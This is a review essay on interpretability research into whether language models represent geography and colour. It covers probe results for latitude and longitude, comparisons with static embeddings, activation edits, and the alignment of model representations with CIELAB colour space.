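Longitude is an awkward target for a linear probe. Fiji, at about 178° east, and Samoa, at about 172° west, are 10 degrees apart, but their longitudes as numbers, 178 and −172, differ by 350. A probe fitted to minimise squared error has to place these neighbours at opposite ends of its scale. Chen and colleagues instead fitted probes to minimise the distance over the Earth's surface. On the resulting map, countries separated clearly, whereas Chinese and Japanese cities had been mixed together before. They judged the separation by eye, and their inputs included each city's province or district, which gave the model some of the geography.

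Another solution is to predict a position in three dimensions. For latitude φ and longitude λ, a point on a globe of radius 1 has coordinates

x = cos φ cos λ, y = cos φ sin λ, z = sin φ.

In the short post *There is a globe in your LLM*, jacob_drori (2024) fitted linear probes for x, y and z coordinates to the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These coordinates place Fiji and Samoa close together, because the sine and cosine of Fiji's longitude (178°) are nearly the same as those of Samoa's (−172°). The predictions for places not used to fit the probes form a recognisable globe, with an average error of 535 miles (about 860 km), measured in a straight line through the Earth.

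The post's title overstates the evidence. jacob_drori first dropped about 7,000 of the 40,000 places because the model gave the wrong country for them. The model could therefore name the country of every remaining place, and country labels alone would produce a good globe, just as they produce a good flat map. The test places were also a random sample, which leaves open whether the probe could locate places on a continent it was not fitted on. The roundness comes from the target coordinates, since a probe fitted to three coordinates outputs three coordinates whatever the shape of the data inside the model.

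*Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2025) makes a more direct comparison. It calculates the distances between cities on a flat plane, on a cylinder, straight through a sphere and along the Earth's surface, then tests which set best matches the models' activations. The distances through the sphere fitted best in every model tested. This is better evidence for a curved map than the globe probe provides, although the true shape may be none of these four. Gurnee and Tegmark had guessed that models use a less tidy structure, a mesh of reference points at several scales, with each place stored as a blend of the nearest points.

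Text-only models do represent some other things as loops. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) shows that Mistral 7B arranges the days of the week in a circle. A phrase such as "very early on Monday" falls between Sunday and Monday, so positions between the seven days also have meaning.

Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, looked for a similar loop in longitude without fitting a probe. They used text embeddings, lists of numbers that a model returns for a whole piece of text, from Google's commercial model text-embedding-004. They made an axis by subtracting the embeddings of places at one end of a range from those at the other, then scored each city by the cosine similarity between its embedding and that axis. It is unclear whether the model's training included images.

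They divided the world into three arcs and made a separate axis for each. The table compares the order of the scores with the true order of the cities using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Arc, going east | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| Manhattan to Budapest | 0.788 |
| Budapest to Tokyo | 0.451 |
| Tokyo to Manhattan | 0.848 |

The third arc crosses the date line, where longitude jumps from 180 to −180. The score of 0.848 is evidence against the embeddings storing longitude as a plain number. If they did, an axis from Tokyo (140) to Manhattan (−74) would run backwards through Europe, and the cities on each side of the date line would come out in reverse order, with Auckland before Sydney and Los Angeles before Honolulu. Feuerstein and colleagues cautiously conclude that the model may be capturing a circular longitude.

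It may also be doing something simpler. The inputs named the country as well as the city, and five regional clusters in the right order would give a τ of about 0.8 even if the cities within each cluster were shuffled. Even if three axes each work on their own arc, they may not form a circle together. A single probe for the sine and cosine of longitude would test directly whether they do. The globe probe is close to this test because its x and y must place every city around one axis at once. Its success suggests that the circle is at least linearly recoverable in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

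Feuerstein and colleagues applied the same method to world news from May 2020 to October 2025. They averaged the embeddings of each day's news and made axes from early and late days. The scores ordered the days between those endpoints well but did not reliably order the days before or after them. An axis made from nearby dates also worked better than one for the whole period. They conclude that the axis follows the drift of topics in the news and that there is no universal direction for time. Barenholtz's missing blocks of death years fit that explanation, although they come from different models and a much longer period.

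### Larger and newer models

*On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) used the same kind of probe to test about ten families of text models on the world places, including GPT-2, BERT, OPT and Pythia. Even very small models gave a recognisable map, and accuracy rose consistently with size, although the gaps in accuracy between regions did not close. Size was not the only factor, since BERT-Large, with 336 million parameters, did as well as a Pythia model three times larger. Llama-2 also did much better than Pythia in the 2023 study, and Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Llama-2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion.

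Larger models also produce more numbers per token, which could raise a probe's score by giving it more inputs. Godey and colleagues tested this by joining each activation list to a copy of itself, which makes it longer without adding information, and the scores fell slightly. Barenholtz used a stricter control, compressing every model's activations to 300 numbers. Llama-2-7B still scored 0.86 for latitude and 0.87 for longitude, while Pythia-2.8B scored 0.74 and 0.78, so the stronger model's advantage is not just a result of its longer activation lists.

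A more recent survey seems to contradict the trend. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, probed 17 models from the Qwen, Llama 3, Phi, Mistral and Gemma 2 families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. None of the 17 accepts images, which is weaker than knowing that none was trained on them. R² ranged from 0.43 to 0.68, with no clear rise with size:

| Model | Latitude | Longitude |
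|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.58 | 0.45 |

These scores come from only 45 cities, so each probe learned thousands of weights from 36 cities and was tested on the other 9. Differences between models are therefore mostly noise, and the low scores do not mean that these models have worse maps than Llama-2. When Wu and colleagues shuffled the coordinates among the cities, the scores dropped to about zero. The study is good evidence that geography can be decoded from models in five families, but it provides little evidence about the effect of scale.

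Within a single city, newer models have not clearly improved on the New York result. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) covers GPT, Qwen and Gemma models, including GPT-OSS, which it classes as text-only. The researchers clustered the models' activations for locations in Los Angeles and plotted the clusters on a map. Without special training, the clusters were scattered almost at random. Clustering picks up only the strongest differences between activations, so it could miss a weaker spatial pattern that a probe would find. Training the models on descriptions paired with locations lowered the error of coordinate probes in every case, and with some ways of supplying the location, the clusters also formed continuous regions on the map.

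## Whether the decoded map is more than word association, and whether models use it

Probes recover a rough world map from Llama-2, but word statistics contain one too. To find out what the language model adds, a researcher has to run the same probe on static embeddings of the same names and compare the scores.

Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, made an early comparison of this kind with 3,527 cities of at least 100,000 people. They trained probes to predict the cities' coordinates from Word2Vec vectors and from the activations of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, text-only models from 2018 and 2019. The best Word2Vec probe missed by 2,612 km on average. The best language model, BERT-Large, missed by 3,077 km, and GPT-2's best result was 4,498 km. Shuffling the coordinates among the cities raised the errors to around 7,000 or 8,000 km, so every model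 encoded some geography, but the language models encoded no more than Word2Vec.

Gurnee and Tegmark attributed this to model size, since the largest of these models had about 345 million parameters and Llama-2-70B has 200 times as many. Liétard and colleagues had found that the larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa beat the smaller ones. But Gurnee and Tegmark did not test static embeddings on their own, much longer list of places. Barenholtz did in 2026, using the same split into fitting and test sets and the same kind of probe.

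### The same probe on static embeddings

Barenholtz first represented each name by the average of its words' vectors. R² for coordinates was 0.50 with GloVe, 0.56 with Word2Vec and 0.59 with fastText, compared with 0.88 for Llama-2-7B. For historical figures' years of death, the three embeddings scored between 0.42 and 0.57.

Some of the clues in the embeddings have little to do with geography. Names of eastern places have vectors closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while names of western places are closer to "ucla" and "purdue", two American universities. Southern places are closer to "dengue". A probe can add up hundreds of such hints to estimate a place's coordinates, even though none of these words contains a coordinate.

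Averaging word vectors gives places with the same name the same vector, so Barenholtz also used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate vector for each Wikipedia article. Each vector is learned from the words around links to the article and from the articles it shares links with. Paris in Texas and Paris in France therefore get different vectors. These vectors are still static, since no network processes the name. The table covers the 5,984 test places with a Wikipedia2Vec vector.

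| Representation | R², latitude | R², longitude | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 | 0.66 | 2,879 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, identified article | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 km |

The article vectors close more than half of the gap in R² between GloVe and Llama-2. Part of this gain comes from better word vectors rather than from knowing which place is meant, since Wikipedia2Vec's averaged word vectors already do better than GloVe's. Identifying the place adds another 0.18 for latitude and 0.13 for longitude. For the year of death, the article vectors reach 0.80 and Llama-2 0.82, a difference within the margin of error.

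The article vectors also match Pythia on R², but Pythia's median error is half as large. R² squares each error, so a few very large errors can offset many good predictions. Pythia places a typical town much more precisely, but it must also make some larger errors. Llama-2 is about three times as precise as the article vectors. Word association therefore accounts for most of the original probes' impressive R², but for much less of their precision.

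Barenholtz acknowledges that the comparison also favours the article vectors in two ways. A language model has to work out which place a name refers to, whereas each article vector is already tied to the right place. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of the list of places. Barenholtz presents them as an existence proof that, once the place is known, fixed word associations are enough to achieve most of the score.

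The layers of Llama-2 and Pythia make the decoded coordinates more accurate by processing a name's tokens together. When Barenholtz averaged the vectors that the models assign to those tokens before the first layer, the averages predicted coordinates with an R² between 0.52 and 0.60, about the same as static embeddings.

### Position within a country

Assigning each place the average position of its country already gives an R² of at least 0.96. A probe that also placed every town correctly within its country could add only about 0.04, so a high R² is very little evidence that a probe captures position within a country.

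To measure that directly, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the predicted and the true positions and correlated what was left. A probe that reads only country labels scores 0 on this measure.

| Representation | Latitude | Longitude |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.35 | 0.23 |

Llama-2 does best, but its correlation of 0.35 accounts for only 12 per cent of the variation in latitude within countries. When Barenholtz discarded this local detail by replacing each of Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country, overall R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude.

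These figures probably understate what the activations contain. The probe is fitted to minimise error over the whole world, and nearly all of that error comes from differences between countries, so it measures local layout poorly. Barenholtz also removed from the activations everything that a linear formula could predict from a place's country, then fitted a new probe to the remainder. Its R² was about zero, as expected, but it ordered places within countries considerably better, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude in Llama-2. Also removing what GloVe could predict lowered these to 0.46 and 0.39, while removing a random part of the same size hardly changed the correlations.

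Llama-2 therefore holds a fair amount of geography below the level of countries, most of which a linear formula cannot extract from GloVe. This is the best evidence in the study for something finer than country labels. It does not show that the model records coordinates, because a model that recorded only each town's state or province would also order towns within a country, and about a quarter of the names on the list mention the state or province.

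Linear probes failed on every representation when whole continents were held out. Llama-2's R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, GloVe's was −0.52 and −0.89, and the article vectors' was −0.03 and −0.68. Llama-2 was not consistently better than GloVe. Its typical error in latitude was about half as large for Asia (6.5 degrees against 12.0) but larger for the Americas (26.6 against 19.1), and its longitudes for the Americas were off by about 150 degrees. A linear probe would also fail on a curved map, so this result is evidence only against a single flat coordinate system. On held-out periods, all the static vectors had a negative R², while Llama-2 and Pythia had a small positive R².

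Barenholtz argues that accurate decoding, even on names left out of the fit, cannot distinguish an internal model of the world from word associations, but does not conclude that language models lack such a model. The argument seems right for R² on a random sample of places. It is less clear for the precision of the predictions and the order within countries, where the language models keep a lead that might come from richer associations or from something closer to a map. The largest model in the comparison was Llama-2-7B, so larger ones may have a bigger lead.

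### Neurons that follow place and date

A map could also be present in the activations without influencing what the model writes. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for signs of use in individual neurons, which are units inside a layer that each compute a weighted sum of the activations and, depending on the result, add a fixed pattern to them. They searched Llama-2 for neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe's weights, and found several whose output varies with latitude, longitude or date. The output of one neuron in Llama-2-7B has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books.

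Gurnee and Tegmark consider these neurons very strong evidence that the model uses the information, because next-token training alone produced them and no one fitted them to coordinates or dates. This answers the worry that the probe created the pattern. But a neuron that responds to a region's vocabulary would also correlate with latitude, so the correlation does not show what the neuron contributes.

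Their interventions address that more directly. They gave Llama-2-7B the title and creator of a famous song, film or book, followed by "was written in 19", so that the next token would give the decade. They held the date neuron at a series of fixed values and ran nine other neurons from the same layer for comparison. Changing the date neuron alone changed the predicted decade in all three cases. Three prompts are a small sample, but this is the kind of effect we would expect if the model uses the neuron to predict dates.

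They did no such test for places. Instead, they set two space neurons to zero, one at a time, while the model ran on Wikipedia articles, and listed the ten contexts in which its predictions worsened most. For one neuron, most of these were descriptions of climate. After "tropical savanna climate (Köppen", the correct climate code, "Aw", became about eight times less probable. For the other, many were phrases such as "one of the oldest cities in", where the next word was "Europe". The model does use these neurons, but both results can be explained without coordinates, because the label hypothesis predicts a neuron for tropical climates and a neuron for Europe.

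### Editing where a place is

Chen and colleagues edited activations in GPT-Neo, a text-only model with 1.3 billion parameters. They changed the activations for a city's name along the directions that a probe finds, so that the probe's output would be a different position, then had the model complete a sentence about which country the city is in.

Moving the cities closer to their true positions raised accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while moving them away lowered it by about 50 points, to almost nothing. The drop is less informative than its size suggests, because 80 steps in the wrong direction may push the activations outside the range in which the model works at all. A separate test, in which a classifier read the country from the model's last layer, did include random changes, which had no effect.

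In their most specific test, they changed Tokyo's coordinates to those of Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores moved in the expected direction, rising for Argentina and Brazil and falling for Japan, China and South Korea, but not by enough to change its answer.

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, asked Llama-2 directly for numbers, including latitude, longitude, elevation and birth year. For each property, they used 1,000 well-known people or places to find directions in the activations that predict the model's own answers. They then shifted the activations for 100 other people or places along these directions in 80 steps. Llama-2-13B correctly gives Karl Popper's birth year as 1902, and progressively larger shifts changed its answer to 1929, 1957 and 1968.

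They measured how consistently the stated number rises with the size of the shift, where 1 means that it always does. The score was 0.84 for birth year, 0.88 for elevation and 0.55 for longitude. How well a probe could read a property poorly predicted how well an edit could change it. Elevation was the hardest of the six properties to decode (R² of 0.43) but among the easiest to edit. Longitude was easy to decode but hard to edit, perhaps partly because it jumps from 180 to −180.

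The edits also changed properties they did not target, which makes these results harder to interpret. In Llama-2-13B, the average score was 0.85 for the targeted property and 0.58 for the others. In the 7B model, the gap was smaller, with scores of 0.65 and 0.53. Some spillover is reasonable, since a person born later usually dies later. But Heinzerling and Inui suspect that the directions partly encode a general sense of larger and smaller numbers. An edit that makes the model give a larger latitude may be making it give larger numbers of every kind, without changing where it locates the place.

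Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, ran a newer experiment that uses no numbers. They edited the activations of four Llama and Qwen models that take no image input, to change which country a place belongs to. To move Paris to Germany, they subtracted a "part of France" direction from the activations for "Paris" and added a "part of Germany" direction. The edit succeeded if the model then assigned a higher probability to Germany than to France. They learned how to find such directions from places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested the method on places in Asia and Africa.

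For places, the edits succeeded in 55 to 65 per cent of cases, depending on the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate averaged 56 per cent across places and four other subjects, such as people and organisms, compared with 0.14 per cent for edits of the same size in random directions. The new answer became the model's top choice among all the options in only 31 per cent of cases. The change sometimes carried over to higher levels, so that moving a city to a country on another continent also changed the city's continent.

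This is the clearest evidence that language models use a representation of where places are. However, that representation is a hierarchy of membership, in which a city belongs to a country, which belongs to a region and a continent. Sakata and colleagues found the same kind of structure for athletes, companies and animals, which have no coordinates.

Distance has received less attention. De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma 2 2B, a text-only model, processes the word "near" in *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching*. They gave the model sentences about 249 British towns in two versions, one placing the town "near the city of" and the other a stated distance away, from five to a thousand miles. They then copied activations from the "near" version into the distance version and checked whether the model's predictions for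 the next word, a city name, became more like those for "near".

The copying had its strongest effect in the early layers, at the last token of the number, and the effect was generally larger for distances in the hundreds of miles. This shows that the model uses stated distances. But the measure compares whole sets of probabilities, so it does not show whether the cities that became more probable are closer to the town. The intervention also replaces a distance given in the prompt and does not change the model's representation of where the town is. De Sabbata and colleagues call the results preliminary.

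### Objects described in a prompt

The same question arises for layouts a model has just read about. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) used sentences such as "The cup is above the table", with 61 household objects and six relations (above, below, left, right, in front and behind). Their main model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a text-only model.

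Probes identified the relation almost perfectly, which is unsurprising because the sentence states it. If the model also arranges the relations as in real space, its directions for "above" and "below" should be exact opposites. In the full activations of layer 24, left and right were 15 degrees from exact opposites, above and below were 63 degrees off, and in front and behind were 84 degrees off, close to unrelated. After Tehenan and colleagues compressed the six directions to three dimensions, all three pairs came within about 12 degrees of exact opposites. But compression keeps the strongest differences between the directions and discards much of the rest, so it can make a weak opposition look nearly perfect.

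For the causal test, they asked the model where the object was and added one of these directions to its activations at the last token, just before it answered. They counted an edit as a success if the answer contained the intended word, and tried each relation 100 times.

| Relation added | Successes out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Above | 100 |
| Below | 100 |
| Left | 100 |
| Right | 79 |
| In front | 62 |
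| Behind | 5 |

The overall rate is 74.3 per cent. Tehenan and colleagues conclude that the model uses the spatial representation when it generates text. They suggest that "in front of" was harder because it spans several tokens, but that does not explain the near-total failure of "behind".

The successes may also have a simpler explanation. Adding a direction that separates sentences containing "above" from the others may just make the word "above" more probable, especially when the direction is added immediately before the answer. To rule this out, the researchers could have asked a question whose answer follows from the new position without repeating the word. For example, if the cup is now above the table, the table should be below the cup, and a lamp above the cup should also be above the table. They did not test such consequences. Their definition of a spatial model also leaves out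 distance.

Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, did test whether changing a model's representation of one item also changes its answers about related items, using family trees, age comparisons and other non-geographic relations. In their main example, from Gemma-3-27B, the prompt might state that Alice has a daughter Beth and Beth has a daughter Carol. The researchers replaced the activations at the first mention of Beth with those for Eve, taken from a prompt about another family. The model then answered as if Eve were Alice's daughter and Carol's mother. Gemma-3-27B was also trained on images, but the pattern held in every model able to do the task, including text-only Llama-3.1 models.

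After an edit, the models also updated facts that the edit did not mention, as a world model should. But Qin and colleagues found that the models mainly stored separate links between pairs and combined them when a question required it, without first placing everyone in a common coordinate system. If models handle spatial descriptions this way, they could answer many questions about a layout without a map of it. This finding is about relations learned from a prompt, and models may store geography learned in training differently.

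### Results that would separate a map from association

If a probe correctly ordered the places within a region left out of its training data, that would be good evidence of a map. For example, a researcher could fit the probe without any French places, then check whether it puts Lille north of Lyon and Lyon north of Marseille. The score should be a correlation within France, which ignores errors in the country's overall position and scale, so it would not penalise a map for being curved or shifted. Gurnee and Tegmark found that held-out countries as a whole tend to land in the right direction, and Barenholtz measured the position errors for places on held-out continents. Neither reports the order of places within a held-out region.

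To test whether a model uses the decoded map, a researcher could use the same probe to edit the activations for Lyon so that its decoded position is 300 km further north, still in France, and then ask the model about distances and directions. A model that uses coordinates should give a shorter distance to Paris and a longer one to Marseille, and still name France as the country. An edit half as large should have a smaller effect. If the probe had found only country labels, the edit should not change the answers, and labels for French regions could not have shaped a probe fitted without France. The answers about Lyon's population and founding date should stay the same, which would rule out a general shift towards larger numbers. Random edits of the same size should have no consistent effect. None of the experiments on places described here changes a place's represented position and then tests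 the model's answers about its distance or direction from other places.

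## Colour: comparing models' representations with human colour perception

Researchers can check a decoded latitude against a map, and for colour they have a similar reference called CIELAB. CIELAB gives each colour three coordinates: lightness, a position between green and red, and a position between blue and yellow. Its designers chose the scales so that the distance between two colours approximates how different they look to people.

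A linear probe could convert activations into CIELAB coordinates, but some of the resulting geometry might come from the probe, as with the world map. Another method requires no fitting and compares only the distances between colours.

### Comparing two spaces by their distances

For this comparison, a researcher takes a set of colour terms, calculates the distance between every pair in each space, and correlates the two lists of distances. Neuroscientists developed the method, called representational similarity analysis, to compare brain activity with other data. The two spaces don't need matching axes, and one can have three dimensions and the other thousands.

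On a computer screen, pure red has CIELAB coordinates of about (53, 80, 67), orange (75, 24, 79) and blue (32, 79, −108). The distance from red to orange is √(22² + 56² + 12²), or about 61. The table also gives the other two distances, and the distances between the same colours in two invented models.

| Pair | CIELAB | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 61 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Red and blue | 176 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
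| Orange and blue | 200 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Model A puts the pairs in the same order as CIELAB, so Kendall's τ is 1. Model B puts red closer to blue than to orange. Word associations could easily cause this, because flags and political parties often pair red with blue. Model B gets two of the three comparisons between pairs right and one wrong, so τ is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. A random order of three distances would match perfectly one time in six, so a real test needs far more distances, such as the 153 that eighteen terms give.

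### Colour terms in the models of 2018 to 2020

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to three text-only models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. The colours came from the Munsell chart, a standard set of 330 chips. In an earlier survey, 51 speakers of American English had named every chip. Abdou and colleagues placed each colour term at the average CIELAB position of the chips given that name, and kept the 18 most common terms, including "red", "blue", "maroon" and "lavender".

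They put each colour term into 366 simple sentences, such as "the skirt is red", and averaged the model's activations to get one list of numbers per term. The table gives τ for two of the models, each at its best layer, and for simpler word statistics.

| Representation | τ with CIELAB |
|---|---|
| Co-occurrence counts | 0.11 to 0.17 |
| fastText (static embedding) | 0.23 |
| ELECTRA | 0.23 |
| BERT | 0.24 |

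These correlations are weak but probably not due to chance, because none remained significant when the researchers shuffled the colours among the terms. RoBERTa reached 0.33 when it received the colour term without a sentence, but the average over a model's layers was close to zero in that condition.

Abdou and colleagues conclude that large language models encode the colour space markedly better than simple statistics do. Their distance scores hardly support this, since BERT barely beats fastText even when its best layer is compared with fastText's single set of vectors. The effect of size is clearer. Within the BERT family, τ rose from 0.08 for the smallest model to 0.16 for the standard one and 0.24 for the large one.

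They also fitted linear probes from the terms' activations to the chips' CIELAB coordinates. The share of variation explained was higher than with shuffled colours by 0.76 for BERT, 0.72 for fastText and at least 0.70 for the co-occurrence counts. These scores are much higher than the earlier ones, but the test is easier. The probe's input for each chip was a weighted average of the numbers for the names people gave it, and the test chips had the same names as the chips used for fitting. Even if each term had an arbitrary list of numbers, a probe could learn each term's typical colour and mix those colours in the right proportions. A map built from country labels has the same weakness, which may be why every representation scored about the same here.

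Cool colours such as blue and green aligned worse than warm ones such as red, orange and yellow. Abdou and colleagues connect this with earlier research, which found that people communicate warm colours more efficiently, perhaps because the objects people care about tend to be warm-coloured and backgrounds cool. They suggest that this difference also appears in text. Alignment was also worse for terms that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", where the colour word describes little or nothing that anyone sees. It was better for terms that modify many different nouns. Terms that appear more often in plain statements such as "the banana is yellow" did not align better.

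### Newer models and ten languages

Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, tested five newer text-only models and PaliGemma2, which also learned from images. Their main dataset has 8,521 everyday colour descriptions, such as "dark green", in Chinese, English, French, German, Korean, Polish, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Swedish. More than half are in English.

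They scored alignment with centred kernel alignment, which turns the distances in each space into a table of similarities and compares the two full tables. The score is 1 for identical patterns and near 0 for unrelated ones, but scores are not comparable with τ values. The first three columns below are averages over samples of 122 English descriptions. The last two compare English descriptions that contain one of the eleven basic colour terms, such as "bright red", with those that do not, such as "dull teal".

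| Model | Highest score | Final layer | Layer with highest score | Highest, basic term | Highest, no basic term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.26 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.25 | 0.17 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

Alignment is weak, peaks in the early layers and fades towards the output. Loyola and colleagues attribute the fading to the training objective, since the last layers prepare to predict the next token, which doesn't require similar colours to have similar activations. They think basic colour terms improve alignment because each names a category that corresponds to a region of the colour space.

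Shared words could explain much of this more simply. Three of the five models align best at layer 0, which contains the numbers a model assigns to each token before any processing. At that stage, "dark green" and "light green" are similar mainly because they share the word "green", and their colours are also fairly close. Descriptions without a basic term less often share a word that indicates the colour. Comparing only descriptions with no words in common would show how much alignment remains without this effect.

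Loyola and colleagues also trained linear probes to tell warm colours from cool ones. Accuracy reached 96.7 per cent at layer 6 of Mistral-7B and 95.0 per cent at layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B, then declined. They take this as a sign that alignment predicts how useful a layer is for colour tasks. But Mistral's alignment was highest at layer 0, and only 15 of the 120 correlations between measures of alignment and accuracy were significant, when about 6 would be expected by chance.

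The same measure gave higher scores when applied to matched colours in two languages, averaging between 0.56 and 0.71 at layer 0 and between 0.29 and 0.56 at the last layer. Loyola and colleagues conclude that models learn a geometry of colour language that is partly shared between languages, rather than a geometry of colour perception. The difference in scores may be smaller than it looks, because they found that small samples give higher scores, and most of the languages have only a few hundred descriptions.

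*Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (Singh and Chopra, 2026) avoids shared colour words by using hex codes, the six-character codes that specify colours on web pages. The paper compares the activations of four Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with people's judgements of how similar the colours look. Alignment was weak in the first layers, peaked in the early-middle ones and then declined, though it recovered briefly in Qwen. At the peak, a two-dimensional plot of Llama-3-8B's activations resembled the colour wheel.

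The later peak makes sense if a model needs several layers to interpret a hex code. However, the three pairs of characters in a code such as "#9B081A", a dark red, give the amounts of red, green and blue light. A model could therefore arrange the codes in a wheel by comparing these amounts, without connecting them to anything people have written about how colours look.

### Learning a colour space from a few examples

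In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested whether text-only GPT-2 and GPT-3 models can use the relations between colours. The prompt paired colour names with RGB codes, which give the amounts of red, green and blue light as numbers from 0 to 255, and the model had to name a new code. In the hardest version, the prompt contained six primary and secondary colours plus 57 colours from one region, such as shades of red, and the test colours came from outside that region.

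Many web pages list colour names with their RGB codes, so a model might have memorised the answers. To control for this, Patel and Pavlick rotated the whole colour space. This gives "red" the wrong code but keeps its position relative to "orange" and "blue", so a model can still use the relations between colours but not a memorised table. In another version, they assigned names to codes at random, which destroys the relations too.

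They ran a similar test with compass directions, using small grids of zeros with a single 1. A 1 in the top right corner, for example, means "northeast". The prompt showed only one part of the compass, such as north, east and northeast, and the test covered another part. The table gives the percentage of first answers that GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) got right.

| Test | True codes or directions | Rotated | Random |
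|---|---|---|---|
| Colours from a new region | 23 | 21 | 11 |
| Colours held out at random | 42 | 41 | 14 |
| The same, exact name required | 19 | 18 | 8 |
| Directions from a new part of the compass | 30 | 29 | 8 |

GPT-3 did almost as well with rotated spaces as with true ones, and much worse with random ones. The GPT-2 models, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, correctly named no more than 11 per cent of the colours from a new region. When the prompt showed only north, south, east and west, though, GPT-3 named compounds such as "northeast" correctly 12 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among the eight directions.

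*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a look-up table would struggle to explain the result with rotated colours. That is right for a table of codes and names. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) suggests that the model's colour terms may have nearly the same geometry as RGB space. This is harder to accept, partly because the scoring was generous. "Red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red", so a program could score points by finding the example with the closest numbers and copying its basic colour word. Such a program would do equally well with rotated codes and badly with random ones, though it would know nothing about colour. Patel and Pavlick acknowledge that a rough sense of which numbers are close may be enough for their colour task.

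The exact-name scores are better evidence because the correct name never appeared in the prompt. The model could not copy it whole, although it could sometimes assemble it from parts, such as "dark" from one example and "blue" from another.

### The typical colours of objects

A model could know that orange lies between red and yellow without knowing that carrots are orange. Reporting bias should do the most harm to the second kind of knowledge, since writers rarely mention an object's usual colour.

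Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, used a dataset called CoDa to measure the problem. They asked crowdworkers to rate how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of eleven colours. Of these objects, 198 have a single typical colour (carrots, for example), 208 have a few (apples) and 115 can be almost any colour (shirts).

They then counted colour words directly before the objects' names in Google Books. "Green banana" was more than four times as frequent as "yellow banana". Writers gave a colour in 5.6 per cent of mentions of single-colour objects and 20.3 per cent of mentions of any-colour objects, as reporting bias predicts. Choosing the most frequent colour word gave the right colour for only 44 per cent of the single-colour objects.

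The text-only models they tested, versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT, did no better than these counts. For single-colour objects, the models' colour probabilities had an average correlation of 0.63 with the counts but only 0.40 with people's ratings. Paik and colleagues conclude that reporting bias inherently limits what a model can learn from text alone.

Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, repeated the test with much larger text-only models. They used one prompt, "It is known that most bananas have the color", and compared the probabilities of the eleven colour words. For the PaLM and GPT-3 models, five other objects and their colours came before the prompt. The table gives the percentage of objects for which the most probable word was right.

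| Source of the answer | Parameters | All objects | Single-colour objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Books counts | – | 36 | 44 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 335 million | 38 | 43 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 36 | 40 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 44 | 53 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 58 | 73 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 65 | 81 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 63 | 82 |

The two studies disagree mainly because of model size. The largest model that Paik and colleagues tested had 1.5 billion parameters. Their method favoured the models more than Liu and colleagues' did, because they tried several phrasings for every object and kept the best result. With the single prompt that Liu and colleagues used, RoBERTa-Large fell to 7 per cent without examples and 15 per cent with five.

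Scores also depended on the prompt. Without examples, the largest PaLM model scored only 43 per cent on all objects, little more than the word counts did. The model probably contained the colour information but needed examples to produce the right kind of answer. GPT-3 scored 56 per cent with "most" in the prompt, 27 per cent with "some" and 14 per cent with "no". This sensitivity to wording is reasonable, because "some bananas are green" is true.

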